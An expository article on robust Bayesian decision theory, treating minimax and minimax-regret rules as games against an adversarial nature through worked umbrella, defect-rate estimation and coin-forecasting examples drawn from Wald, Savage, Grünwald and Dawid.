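# Robust Bayesian belief as a zero-sum game against an adversarial nature

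## Decisions under uncertainty as a game against nature

Robust Bayesian analysis is a part of statistics and decision theory for people who must act without knowing the relevant probabilities. In ordinary Bayesian theory, the decision maker specifies one probability distribution over the possible states of the world and should choose the act with the best average result under it. In the robust version, the decision maker specifies a set of distributions and should choose the act whose worst average result across the set is best. Mathematically, this is a two-player game. The decision maker chooses an act, and the other player, called nature, chooses the state of the world or the distribution that generates it and gains whatever the decision maker loses.

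Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved the minimax theorem, on which the subject rests. Abraham Wald built a theory of statistics on the same idea over the next two decades, and Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, used axioms to compare rules for playing such games. Grünwald and Dawid (2004), in *Game Theory, Maximum Entropy, Minimum Discrepancy and Robust Bayesian Decision Theory*, showed that under broad conditions nature's best choice is the distribution with the greatest entropy, in a general sense explained below. A cautious decision maker therefore acts as if they believed this single distribution, because the cautious act is a best reply to it. The distribution is a reasonable thing to believe in some problems but reflects little except the decision maker's caution in others, and it is hard to tell which case one is in.

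### Acts, losses and chances

Suppose someone is about to leave home and does not know whether it will rain. There are two acts and two states of the world. A loss is a number that measures how bad an act is in a given state. The losses here are as follows.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the umbrella at home | 4 | 0 |
| Take the umbrella | 1 | 2 |

A soaking costs 4, a day spent carrying a useless umbrella costs 2, and a walk through the rain underneath one costs 1.

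An act's expected loss is the average of its losses, weighted by the chances of the two states. If the chance of rain is p, leaving the umbrella has an expected loss of 4p, and taking it has an expected loss of 1 × p + 2 × (1 − p), or 2 − p. A Bayes act is an act with the least expected loss under one given distribution. Here, the Bayes act is to leave the umbrella when p is below 0.4 and to take it when p is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4, both acts have an expected loss of 1.6, so both are Bayes acts.

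All this presupposes a value for p. Without one, a person can still compare worst cases. Leaving the umbrella can cost 4 and taking it can cost at most 2, so the minimax act, the one whose worst case is least bad, is to take it. (Where a problem counts gains instead of losses, the same rule has the name maximin.)

A randomised act, which is a lottery over acts, can improve on the guarantee of 2. For example, the decision maker could draw a ball from an urn of five, one of them black, and leave the umbrella at home only if the ball is black. The expected loss is 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 in rain and 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 in dry weather. This act is an equalizer, meaning that it has the same expected loss under every distribution in play. No other mixture has a better worst case, because leaving the umbrella more often than one time in five raises the expected loss in rain above 1.6, and leaving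 it less often raises the expected loss in dry weather above 1.6. The guarantee applies only to the average loss, and the decision maker still loses 4 on about one rainy day in five.

### Von Neumann's theorem

In a zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. The order in which the players commit to their choices can matter a great deal. Suppose that neither player may randomise. If the decision maker commits first, the best choice is to take the umbrella; nature then chooses dry weather, and the loss is 2. If nature commits first, its best choice is rain, because the decision maker then takes the umbrella and loses 1, whereas on a dry day they would leave it at home and lose nothing. The game has no settled outcome because there is a gap between these two losses.

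Lotteries close the gap. By drawing from the urn, the decision maker can hold the expected loss down to 1.6 whatever nature does. Nature has a matching lottery: if it makes rain fall with probability 0.4, both acts cost 1.6, and the decision maker cannot get below that figure. Von Neumann proved that this always happens in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many options on each side. Write L(P, ζ) for the expected loss when nature plays the distribution P and the decision maker plays the possibly randomised act ζ. The theorem then reads

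min over ζ of max over P of L(P, ζ) = max over P of min over ζ of L(P, ζ).

The left side is the smallest loss that the decision maker can guarantee, and the right side is the largest loss that nature can force. The right side can never exceed the left, because a player who knows the other's choice can do at least as well as one who doesn't. The hard part is proving that the two are equal. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) reports that von Neumann presented the work to a seminar in Göttingen in December 1926. He also described randomising as a draw from an urn, with the player setting the probabilities.

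A saddle point, or equilibrium, is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by departing alone. In the umbrella example, it consists of the one-in-five lottery and a 0.4 chance of rain. The lottery gives the decision maker an expected loss of 1.6 whatever the weather, so nature cannot gain by changing the chance of rain. When that chance is 0.4, every act has the same expected loss of 1.6, so the decision maker cannot gain by giving up the lottery. Nature's half of the saddle point is the worst-case distribution, which statisticians in Wald's tradition call the least favourable prior.

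### Entropy as the least attainable loss

A decision maker who knew the chance of rain p would choose the Bayes act and incur an expected loss equal to the smaller of 4p and 2 − p. Nature chooses the p that makes this loss as large as possible.

| Chance of rain | Leave it (4p) | Take it (2 − p) | Least expected loss | One-in-five lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
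| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | **1.6** | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 |

The fourth column, the least expected loss attainable when the distribution is known, rises steeply to a peak at 0.4 and then falls more gently. Grünwald and Dawid call this quantity the generalised entropy of the distribution. It is written H(P) and equals the minimum of L(P, a) over all acts a. It measures how much trouble the uncertainty in P causes someone facing this particular decision, so a different decision yields a different entropy. If the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, the best guess is the mean and the entropy is the variance. If the task is to announce probabilities and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, the result is Shannon entropy.

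The umbrella's entropy peaks at p = 0.4, whereas Shannon's peaks at one half. It is also 1 instead of 0 when rain is certain, because even someone who knows it will rain incurs a loss by walking through it. But it shares with Shannon's entropy the property that matters for the game, concavity. This means the entropy of a mixture of two distributions is never below the corresponding average of their entropies. The umbrella's entropy is concave because each act's expected loss in the table is a straight line in p, and the entropy is the lower edge of these lines, which can only bend downwards.

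### A forecast that narrows the possibilities

So far nature could pick any chance of rain between 0 and 1. Now suppose a trusted forecaster can say only that the chance is between 0.5 and 0.7. The decision maker then holds a set of probability distributions, one for each chance in that range, which the philosopher Isaac Levi called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee in which each distribution is one member's opinion and the members together make up a single person's state of belief. No member's opinion carries more weight than another's.

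The credal set in the game, usually written Γ (gamma), must be closed and convex. Closed here means that the set includes its end points, 0.5 and 0.7, and convex means that it contains every average of its members. Grünwald and Dawid point out that, because the set is convex, nature never needs to randomise among distributions, since tossing a fair coin between a 0.5 and a 0.7 chance of rain amounts to choosing 0.6.

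A robust Bayes act, also called Γ-minimax, is an act that minimises the greatest expected loss over Γ. As p goes from 0.5 to 0.7, the expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home rises from 2 to 2.8, while the expected loss from taking it falls from 1.5 to 1.3. Taking the umbrella therefore has a worst case of 1.5, which is lower than the lottery's 1.6, and adding any probability of leaving it behind raises that worst case. The robust Bayes act is to take the umbrella without randomising.

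Nature chooses 0.5, the *lowest* chance of rain that the forecast allows, because a person who already carries an umbrella loses more on a dry day than on a wet one. The entropy gives the same answer, since the least expected loss between 0.5 and 0.7 is 2 − p, which is greatest at 0.5. The worst-case distribution is therefore the worst for someone who responds well to it, and it need not give the highest probability to the most frightening event.

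A forecast that narrows the set improves the guarantee only if it rules out the distributions nature would otherwise choose. If the forecaster had said "between 0.3 and 0.6", the set would still have contained 0.4, so nature would have chosen 0.4 as before and the guarantee would have stayed at 1.6.

The robust Bayes rule lies between two older ones, ordinary Bayes and minimax. Lim and Park (2026) explain in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that it reduces to ordinary Bayes when the credal set contains only one distribution, and to minimax when the set contains every distribution. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, compares it with several other rules for credal sets, including an optimistic one that judges each act by its best expected result.

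### What the game assumes about nature

Grünwald and Dawid assume that nature's move does not depend on the act. Both players move at the same time, then reveal their moves and settle the loss. This is plainly true of the weather, and the value of the lottery depends on it. If nature could see which ball was drawn from the urn before choosing the weather, it would send rain whenever the umbrella stayed at home and sunshine whenever it did not, and the lottery's expected loss would be 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.4. Always taking the umbrella would then be better, with a loss of 2. The lottery keeps its value if nature knows the odds in the urn, as long as it does not see the draw.

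Some writers give nature the second move. In Sniedovich's *Wald's Mighty Maximin*, a tutorial on worst-case reasoning, the decision maker chooses an act and nature responds with the worst state for that act. Sniedovich does not look for an equilibrium. Under this rule, someone who isn't allowed to randomise takes the umbrella, which guarantees a payoff of 2. The rule is usable, and much of engineering relies on something like it. But it doesn't supply a belief that would justify the chosen act, which is what makes the simultaneous game interesting here. Nature responds to the umbrella with a dry day, and anyone who expected a dry day would have left the umbrella at home.

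Nature's hostility is a separate matter from the timing, and the decision maker doesn't have to believe in it. Lim and Park describe the game against nature as a common proof strategy for finding the minimax rule and showing that it is minimax. The rule's guarantee holds whether nature is hostile or indifferent. The lottery's expected loss, for example, is 1.6 whatever the weather.

The fiction of an adversarial nature affects how much extra loss a person accepts in exchange for the guarantee. If it rains one day in ten, someone who always leaves the umbrella at home loses 0.4 a day on average, a quarter of the loss from the lottery. Kjeldsen mentions the old complaint that the minimax solution is too defensive, and Sniedovich compares the extra loss to an insurance premium.

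Guarding against the worst case can be expensive. Sniedovich imagines a public facility that needs protection from natural disasters, with five possible levels of protection and five scenarios of increasing severity. Including damage, the most expensive project costs $12 million in every scenario, while the next most expensive costs $6 million in the first four and $13 million in the fifth. Minimax selects the most expensive project, which costs $6 million more in four scenarios and saves $1 million in the fifth. That could be sound if the fifth scenario were very likely, but the problem contains no information about likelihood.

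### Is the worst-case distribution a belief?

An ordinary Bayesian would choose the $12 million project only if they gave the fifth scenario a probability of at least six sevenths. Every distribution that meets this condition is a worst-case distribution in Sniedovich's example, which confirms Lim and Park's remark that the least favourable prior need not be unique. The game therefore gives a planner a range of possible beliefs, all of them pessimistic.

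The umbrella's 0.4 is less alarming, but it too was calculated from the losses, without any observation of the sky. If the walker puts on an expensive suit, so that the loss from a soaking rises from 4 to 9, the two acts break even where 9p = 2 − p, and the worst-case chance of rain drops to 0.2, even though the suit has no effect on the weather. Lim and Park explain that a Bayesian's prior describes what the person believes and serves for any decision, whereas the least favourable prior belongs to one decision problem and depends on the acts available in it. They add that it need not represent what the decision maker really believes.

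Someone who believed that the chance of rain was 0.4 would be indifferent between taking the umbrella, leaving it, and any lottery over the two, so this belief alone gives no reason to prefer the one-in-five lottery. Only someone who also wants a guarantee has a reason to choose it.

Still, the case against calling such a probability a belief is weaker when the credal set reflects evidence. In the second version of the problem, nature chose 0.5 from a range that the forecaster supplied, so a person who acts on 0.5 is acting on a probability that the evidence permits. How much the evidence and the losses each contribute to such a number will vary from problem to problem. Grünwald and Dawid present their mathematics without advocating or criticising either maximum entropy or the robust Bayes approach. That leaves open whether a probability chosen by an imaginary opponent ever deserves to be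 called a belief, and if so, what the credal set and the losses must be like.

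## Estimating an unknown proportion: Wald's minimax theory

Unlike the walker in the umbrella problem, a statistician usually has data before acting. Suppose a factory inspector tests 100 parts chosen at random from a very large batch to estimate what proportion is defective. If five are defective, the obvious estimate is 5%. With squared error as the loss, Wald's minimax theory gives 9.1%, and if none of the 100 is defective it gives 4.5%. Both figures follow from a valid proof, and they show how a worst-case prior can come from the design of an experiment instead of from evidence.

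### Choosing a rule before seeing the data

Wald asked statisticians to choose a decision rule, which states in advance what they would conclude from every possible sample. In *On the Principles of Statistical Inference*, the text of lectures he gave in February 1941, Wald (1942) attached a loss to each possible error and averaged it over the samples that might occur to get the rule's risk. Risk depends on the true state of the world, which the statistician doesn't know, so each rule has a risk function with one value for each possible state.

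Wald wanted a single framework for estimation, hypothesis testing and problems that are neither. One of his examples is a manufacturer who must decide whether a product's quality is below, between or above two limits. Standard testing practice also fits the framework. A common convention is to limit the chance of a false positive to 5% and require an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025) show in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice* that this amounts to keeping the maximum risk at or below 0.05, when the loss is 1 for a false positive and 0.25 for a missed effect.

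A rule is admissible if no other rule has a risk at least as low in every state and lower in some. Wald thought there could scarcely be an argument against using only admissible rules, but a great many rules are admissible. For instance, Hoff (2013), in *Minimax estimation*, notes that with squared error an inspector may pull every estimate part of the way towards any fixed value strictly between 0 and 1, and the resulting rule is admissible. A rule that always pulls towards 30% is therefore admissible even if the inspector has no reason to choose 30%.

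One can choose among admissible rules by averaging each risk function, giving more weight to the states one finds more credible. Wald considered this very reasonable for anyone who had such weights, but he doubted that a measure of prior belief could "meaningfully be constructed". He therefore defined the best rule as the one with the smallest maximum risk.

### How literally Wald took the opponent

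When Wald set out this definition in the lectures, he described the true distribution as unknown and didn't mention an opponent. Besides his doubts about priors, his main reason for the definition was that, under certain conditions, the best rule has the same risk in every state, so its user knows the exact risk beforehand. He compared this to a confidence interval, which covers the true value with the same probability whatever that value is. He also admitted that any definition of "best" is somewhat arbitrary, and thought that rules minimising an average risk might deserve study as well.

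Wald brought game theory into his work gradually. According to MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, his first paper on the subject, in 1939, already contained risk functions, the least favourable prior and the idea of minimising the greatest risk, and opinions differ on how much it owed to von Neumann's work of 1928. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *Towards Machine Wald*, write that Wald made the debt explicit in his next major paper, in 1945, by citing von Neumann's theorem and the book on games by von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Wald (1949), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, first proved theorems about zero-sum games and then applied them to statistics, showing that minimax rules exist under weak conditions. He published a book with the same title in 1950.

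In the statistical game, nature chooses the process that generates the data, or a prior over such processes, and the statistician chooses a decision rule. The 1949 paper uses the game to derive theorems. The case for minimax in the lectures rests on ignorance of the true state and does not use the game.

### The complete class theorem

Wald used Bayes rules from the start, although he didn't trust priors. Owhadi and Scovel quote his collaborator Jacob Wolfowitz, who thought the Bayes rules in the 1939 paper had discouraged readers because Wald did not stress that they were only a tool. Yet the complete class theorem states that, under regularity conditions, every admissible rule is either a Bayes rule for some prior or a limit of Bayes rules.

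The umbrella problem shows why. Every lottery over taking the umbrella and leaving it is admissible, because changing the odds lowers the expected loss in one kind of weather and raises it in the other. Each lottery is also a Bayes act when the chance of rain is 0.4, where the two acts have equal expected loss. With any finite number of states, each rule corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its risks in the different states. Because rules can be mixed, these points form a convex set, and the admissible rules lie on its lower edge. At each admissible point, some flat surface touches the set without cutting into it. The coefficients in that surface's equation, scaled to add up to one, are a prior that makes the rule Bayes.

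For infinitely many states, Wald's version assumed a convex loss, a compact set of possible decisions and data distributions with densities, according to Owhadi and Scovel. Lucien Le Cam later relaxed these conditions considerably. In the more general form, for any rule, some limit of Bayes rules has equal or lower risk in every state.

This is a substantial point in favour of Bayesians. A statistician who rejects priors, but won't use a rule when another does better in every state, will end up with a rule that some Bayesian would have chosen, or with a limit of such rules. A critic can then work out the prior and ask whether anyone could believe it. But the theorem doesn't identify a correct prior or imply that the statistician believes the one that fits their rule. Being Bayesian also doesn't make a rule good, since the inspector who pulls every estimate towards 30% is in a sense a Bayesian.

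### Deriving the minimax estimate

Let p be the true proportion of defective parts, n the number tested and X the number found defective. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and p. The frequency X/n is correct on average, so its risk is its variance, p(1 − p)/n. The risk is zero when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1/(4n) when p is one half.

A minimax estimate has to lower that peak. One way is to pull the frequency towards one half by giving one half a weight w and the frequency a weight 1 − w. By Hoff's formula, the risk is then

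(1 − w)² p(1 − p)/n + w² (p − ½)².

The first term is the variance, which the pull reduces, and the second is the square of the bias that the pull introduces. Since (p − ½)² equals ¼ − p(1 − p), the risk can also be written as

w²/4 + p(1 − p) × [(1 − w)²/n − w²].

The true proportion drops out if the bracket is zero, which happens when w = 1/(1 + √n). With this weight the estimate is

(X + √n/2) / (n + √n),

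and its risk is 1/(4(1 + √n)²) at every true proportion. The estimate is therefore an equalizer, like the one-in-five lottery in the umbrella problem. For 100 parts it is (X + 5)/110. The inspector in effect adds ten imaginary tests, five of them defective, to the hundred real ones.

To be minimax, a rule with constant risk must also be a Bayes rule. An inspector who discarded 75 of the 100 results and applied the formula to the other 25 would also have constant risk, but that risk would be more than three times as large.

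The relevant priors are the Beta distributions. Beta(a, b) is a distribution over proportions with density proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1). A Bayesian who starts from it and finds X defective parts among n will estimate (X + a)/(n + a + b), as if they had already seen a defective parts and b sound ones. If a and b are both √n/2, this is exactly the constant-risk estimate. (If both shrink towards zero, it approaches X/n, so the plain frequency is a limit of Bayes rules.)

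UW-Madison's *Stat 710 Lecture 3* (2019) gives a short proof that a Bayes rule with constant risk is minimax. The proof compares such a rule δ, with prior π and constant risk c, to any other rule T.

1. The greatest risk of T is at least its average risk under π, because a maximum is never below an average.
2. The average risk of T under π is at least that of δ, because δ is Bayes against π.
3. The average risk of δ is c, which is also its greatest risk.

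So no other estimate has a maximum risk below c. The Bayes estimate is unique under squared error, so the inequality in step 2 is strict and δ is the only minimax estimate. Nature cannot make the statistician lose more than c on average, because δ has an average loss of c under every prior. Beta(√n/2, √n/2) is therefore a worst-case prior, and it forms a saddle point with δ.

Hodges and Lehmann, in *Some Applications of the Cramer-Rao Inequality*, traced this method to Wald's 1939 paper and called it completely satisfactory whenever the minimax estimate is Bayes for some prior. In *Some Problems in Minimax Point Estimation* (1950), they used squared error to find explicit minimax estimates for several problems. They also showed that the statistician never needs to randomise when the loss is a convex function of the estimate, as squared error is, so the inspector does not need an urn. Such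 explicit solutions were rare, and Wolfowitz warned that anyone who tried to apply Wald's 1950 book to a specific problem was likely to be disappointed, because there was no satisfactory general method for finding minimax rules.

### Comparison with the plain frequency

For a sample of 100, the risks are as follows.

| True proportion | Risk of X/n | Risk of minimax estimate | Minimax risk ÷ frequency risk |
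|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00010 | 0.00207 | 21 |
| 0.05 | 0.00048 | 0.00207 | 4.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.00090 | 0.00207 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.00160 | 0.00207 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.00210 | 0.00207 | 0.98 |
| 0.4 | 0.00240 | 0.00207 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.00250 | 0.00207 | 0.83 |

The table is symmetric about one half. The minimax estimate does better when the true proportion is between about 0.29 and 0.71, but its advantage is never more than 17%. Outside that range the plain frequency does better, and much better near 0 and 1. If the true defect rate is 5%, the minimax estimate from 100 tests is about as accurate as the plain frequency from 23. Few factories have defect rates near one half, so the plain frequency is the better choice for most inspectors.

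A larger sample doesn't help either. With 10,000 tests, the minimax estimate has lower risk than the frequency only when the true proportion is between about 0.43 and 0.57, and the reduction is at most 2%. At a true proportion of 0.05, its risk is more than five times that of the frequency, a larger ratio than with the smaller sample.

These figures also weaken Wald's argument from constant risk. Knowing the risk in advance is convenient, but here the risk is constant largely because the minimax estimate is less accurate wherever the frequency is very accurate. When the defect rate is low, an inspector who uses the minimax estimate has a predictable risk but a larger error.

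### A prior that depends on the sample size

The standard deviation of the worst-case prior is 1/(2√(1 + √n)), so it shrinks as the planned sample grows.

| Planned sample | Worst-case prior | Its standard deviation | Standard error of X/n at p = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Beta(1, 1), uniform | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 100 | Beta(5, 5) | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | Beta(50, 50) | 0.05 | 0.005 |

An inspector who plans four tests acts as if every proportion of defective parts were equally likely. With 100 planned tests, the inspector acts as if there were a 27% chance that fewer than 40% of the parts are defective, and with 10,000 this chance falls to about 2%. Only the number of planned tests differs between the three cases. The inspector has not tested any parts yet, so no evidence about them justifies the change.

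The sample frequency is least accurate when p is one half, so nature gains by choosing p near that value. But if nature always chose one half, the statistician would announce one half without looking at the data and have no loss. Nature must therefore spread its choices widely enough that the statistician still has to rely on the sample. A larger sample locates p more precisely, so nature can use a narrower spread and keep p closer to one half.

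Choosing a different worst-case prior would not remove the problem. The Bayes estimate depends only on the prior's first n + 1 moments (the averages of p, p², and so on), so any prior that shares these moments with the Beta distribution is also a worst case. Every worst-case prior must share them, so they all have the standard deviation in the table.

For such cases, Lim and Park propose updating the least favourable prior on the data and asking whether the result is a reasonable basis for action. Suppose the inspector finds 500 defective parts among 10,000. The updated prior has a mean of 5.45%, while the observed frequency is 5%, with a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points. The minimax estimate is thus two standard errors above the observed frequency, only because the prior encodes a strong initial opinion in favour of one half that the inspector never held.

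The worst-case prior depends on the loss as well as the sample size. Suppose the inspector divides the squared error by p(1 − p), so that a given error counts for more when defects are very rare or very common. The risk of X/n is then 1/n at every proportion strictly between 0 and 1, and X/n is the Bayes estimate for a uniform prior. By the same proof, X/n is now minimax, and the uniform prior is a worst-case prior for every n. This loss arguably suits the factory better, since mistaking 1% for 5% is usually more serious than mistaking 48% for 52%. The strange prior therefore came from combining the minimax rule with one particular loss.

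### What the guarantee is worth

With 100 tests, the minimax estimate has a root mean squared error of 4.5 percentage points whatever the true proportion, and no other estimate has a smaller maximum. The plain frequency's error can reach 5 points, and it would need 121 tests to match the minimax figure. If each test destroys an expensive part and the inspector has no idea of the proportion, saving 21 tests may be worth some loss of accuracy at some proportions. The minimax guarantee requires no prior, so disagreement about the prior doesn't affect it.

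The estimate also converges on the true proportion. It differs from the observed frequency by at most 1/(2(1 + √n)), which is 4.5 percentage points for 100 tests and half a point for 10,000. Although the worst-case prior narrows as the planned sample grows, the standard error of the frequency shrinks faster, so the data still outweigh the prior. With a large sample, an inspector who uses the minimax estimate will be less accurate than necessary for most proportions, but not far wrong.

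Minimax can also be defended as a way for people to agree. Armstrong and colleagues recount an argument by the statistician Leonard Savage, who elsewhere criticised minimising the greatest loss as pessimistic. In his argument, a group whose members between them hold every possible prior must choose one rule. The minimax rule minimises the expected loss of the worst-off member. Savage did not expect every group to accept it, but he thought one might if the greatest risk was small, since then "no member will feel that the suggestion is a serious mistake".

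The agreement has to be binding because some members will want to withdraw once they see the data. A member who was confident that about 5% of the parts were defective, and then saw five defective parts in a hundred, would be reluctant to report 9.1%. Armstrong and colleagues point out that researchers make this kind of commitment when they register an analysis plan before running an experiment.

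Savage's argument also suggests a remedy, since real groups don't contain every possible opinion. Armstrong and colleagues note that it applies equally to a group whose priors form a limited set, and then gives the robust Bayes rule for that set. Suppose the factory's records convince everyone that at most 20% of the parts are defective. Nature can no longer choose proportions near one half, and the greatest risk of the plain frequency from 100 tests falls to 0.0016. That is already lower than the 0.00207 of Wald's estimate, which also guards against defect rates above 20%.

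## A coin that is fair or two-headed: minimising loss or regret

The minimax estimate of a defect rate is often less accurate than the plain frequency, but it does change with the test results. In some other problems, a person who minimises the greatest loss ignores the data. Leonard Savage raised this objection soon after Wald's book came out, and he proposed minimising the greatest regret instead. Regret is a person's loss minus the loss they would have had if they had known a stated fact, such as the true state of the world, and made the best choice.

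### Savage's objection

Manski, in *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, quotes a 1951 article in which Savage called the minimax rule "ultra-pessimistic". Savage complained that in some cases a person who follows the rule would act as if they knew nothing, no matter how relevant an experiment they ran.

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) describes someone who is about to climb a ladder and realises that it may be defective. Throwing it away and buying another means a loss of 1, whether or not the ladder is defective. Using it means a loss of 10 if it is defective, because of the injury, and a gain of 1 if it is sound. The minimax act is to throw the ladder away.

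That may be reasonable, but suppose the person can test the ladder for free. No test is perfect, so any plan that allows climbing the ladder after a good result has an expected loss above 1 if the ladder is defective. The only way to guarantee a loss of 1 is to throw the ladder away whatever the test shows. In the game, nature can make the ladder defective for certain, and no test result can change a probability of 1. Savage called the rule "utterly untenable for statistics".

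In Manski's medical version, a planner must choose between an established treatment with a known success rate and a new one that has been through a trial. Keeping the established treatment guarantees its success rate, while any rule that sometimes adopts the new one does worse if the new one is inferior. The cautious planner therefore keeps a treatment that cures half the patients even if the new one cured 95 out of 100 in the trial.

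Savage reported that Wald always stated his rule in terms of losses and was "tentatively sympathetic" towards the version with regret, which he regarded as Savage's invention. But in the problems Wald considered typical, the best act in each state has zero loss, so loss and regret are the same. Estimating a proportion with squared error is one of these problems, because someone who knew the true proportion would report it and lose nothing. The inspector's estimate of 9.1% therefore also minimises the greatest regret, and Savage's objection doesn't apply to it.

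### Subtracting the unavoidable loss

The two rules differ when some states are expensive whatever one does. Here is an extreme case.

| | Loss in state 1 | Loss in state 2 | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 10 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Second act | 9.99 | 9.98 | 0 | 9.98 |

Minimax selects the second act, whose loss is 0.01 lower than the first act's in state 1 but 9.98 higher in state 2. Randomising doesn't help, since any chance of taking the first act raises the loss in state 1 above 9.99. At the saddle point, nature chooses state 1 for certain.

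Someone who minimises the greatest regret takes the first act with probability q, where 0.01q = 9.98(1 − q). This gives q = 9.98/9.99, or about 99.9%, and an expected regret of just under 0.01 in either state.

Nature's worst-case distribution is almost the same in both games, even though the games lead to nearly opposite acts. It gives state 1 a probability of 1 in the loss game and 99.9% in the regret game, the point at which the two acts have equal expected losses. This small difference matters a great deal once there are data, because evidence can overturn a probability of 99.9% but not a certainty.

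If we add a third state in which both acts have a loss of 11, their worst-case losses are equal, so minimax loss no longer distinguishes between them. The new state is a column of zeros in the regret table, so it has no effect on minimax regret.

The person with the ladder also has a use for the test when minimising regret. Throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2, and climbing a defective one has a regret of 9. Without a test, the best plan is to climb with probability 2/11, which gives a greatest regret of 1.64. If a test is right 95% of the time for either kind of ladder, the best plan is to throw the ladder away when it fails and climb it 85% of the time when it passes, which reduces the greatest regret to 0.38. In Manski's medical problem, minimising the greatest regret comes close to adopting whichever treatment has the higher observed success rate, provided that every success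 rate is possible.

Someone who minimises regret won't pay for every relevant experiment. Sadler (2012), in *Minimax and the Value of Information*, discusses an argument by Giovanni Parmigiani, who constructed relevant experiments for which such a person would never pay anything. Sadler replies that one can always devise some experiment for which they would pay, whereas in some problems no experiment has any value to someone who minimises the greatest loss. Bayesians, too, sometimes refuse to pay for relevant experiments. The objection therefore weakens the case for minimising regret, but doesn't show that the two rules are equally flawed.

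### Forecasting the coin by its worst loss

A forecaster knows that a coin is either two-headed or fair, but not which, and must state a probability h that it will land heads. The loss is log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. A forecaster who gave the outcome a probability of 50% loses 1 bit, and one who gave it 25% loses 2 bits. The expected losses are

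two-headed coin: −log₂ h

fair coin: −½ log₂ h − ½ log₂(1 − h).

With a fair coin, the expected loss is least at h = ½, where it is 1 bit. At that forecast the two-headed coin also costs 1 bit. Any other forecast costs more than 1 bit if the coin is fair, so the minimax forecast is 50%. Nature's best choice is to make the coin fair for certain. (This is a small instance of the maximum entropy theorem, since 50% has the greatest Shannon entropy of all the chances from ½ to 1.)

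To forecast ten tosses, the forecaster assigns a probability to each of the 1,024 possible sequences. If the coin is fair, the best forecast gives every sequence the same probability and loses 10 bits. A forecaster who raises the probability of heads after several heads loses more than 10 bits on average if the coin is fair. The minimax forecast therefore stays at 50% even after nine heads in a row, and the same holds for any larger number of tosses.

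Suppose a colleague starts with even odds that the coin is fair or two-headed and updates by Bayes' rule. If the coin is fair, the colleague's expected loss over 100 tosses is less than 1 bit above the minimax forecaster's 100 bits. If it is two-headed, the colleague loses less than 1 bit in total, while the minimax forecaster still loses 100.

### Forecasting the coin by its worst regret

Now compare the forecaster with someone who knows which coin it is. That person loses nothing with the two-headed coin and 1 bit per toss with the fair one. For a single toss, the regrets are

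two-headed coin: −log₂ h

fair coin: −½ log₂ h − ½ log₂(1 − h) − 1.

As h rises above ½, the regret with the two-headed coin falls and the regret with the fair coin grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Setting them equal gives log₂[h/(1 − h)] = 2, so h/(1 − h) = 4 and the forecast is h = 0.8, or 80% heads. Its regret is −log₂ 0.8, or 0.322 bits, with either coin.

A Bayesian who gave the two-headed coin a probability of 0.6 would make the same forecast, since 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.8. Under log loss, a Bayesian does best by announcing the probability they hold. The forecast is therefore a Bayes act with constant regret, and the proof that the inspector's estimate is minimax applies here with regret in place of risk.

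For n tosses, write ε = 2⁻ⁿ for the chance that a fair coin lands heads every time, and q for the probability that the forecaster gives to that sequence. The forecaster divides the rest equally among the other sequences. The regrets are equal when

log₂[q/(1 − q)] = H(ε)/(1 − ε),

where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the Shannon entropy of an event with probability ε. The starting weight on the two-headed coin is then (q − ε)/(1 − ε).

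| Tosses | Starting weight on two-headed | First forecast of heads | Greatest regret, in bits | Greatest regret if the forecast stays at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 80% | 0.32 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 79% | 0.56 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 76% | 0.90 | 5 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.99 | 10 |

With ten tosses planned, the forecast of heads starts at 75%. It rises to 83% after one head, 90% after two and 99.9% after nine. A single tail proves that the coin is fair, and the forecast drops to 50% and stays there. The starting weight still depends on the number of tosses planned, as Wald's prior depended on the sample size, and no evidence about the coin supports it. But the weight varies only between 0.6 and 0.5, and a few tosses outweigh it.

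### The derived game and the redundancy-capacity theorem

Grünwald and Dawid treat this as a general construction. From any game they form a "derived game" whose loss is the regret

L(P, a) − H(P),

where H(P) is again the generalised entropy, the least attainable expected loss. For a run of n tosses, H(P) is zero with the two-headed coin and n bits with the fair one. In the original game, nature collects those n bits just by making the coin fair, and the forecaster can do nothing about them. The noisiest world wins because it is the most expensive, even though the forecaster's choices make less difference there. In the derived game the n bits cancel. The fair coin itself remains in play, with a weight of 0.4 to 0.5, because a forecaster who is too confident of heads suffers an avoidable loss when it is fair.

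If nature draws the coin from a prior Π, the least expected regret is the entropy of the resulting mixture minus the average entropy of the separate coins. Grünwald and Dawid identify this difference as the expected value of information, which is how much learning which coin it is would reduce the forecaster's loss on average. It is zero if Π makes the fair coin certain, because there is nothing left to learn. To cause regret, nature has to leave the forecaster uncertain about which coin it is, and a forecaster who is uncertain will respond to evidence.

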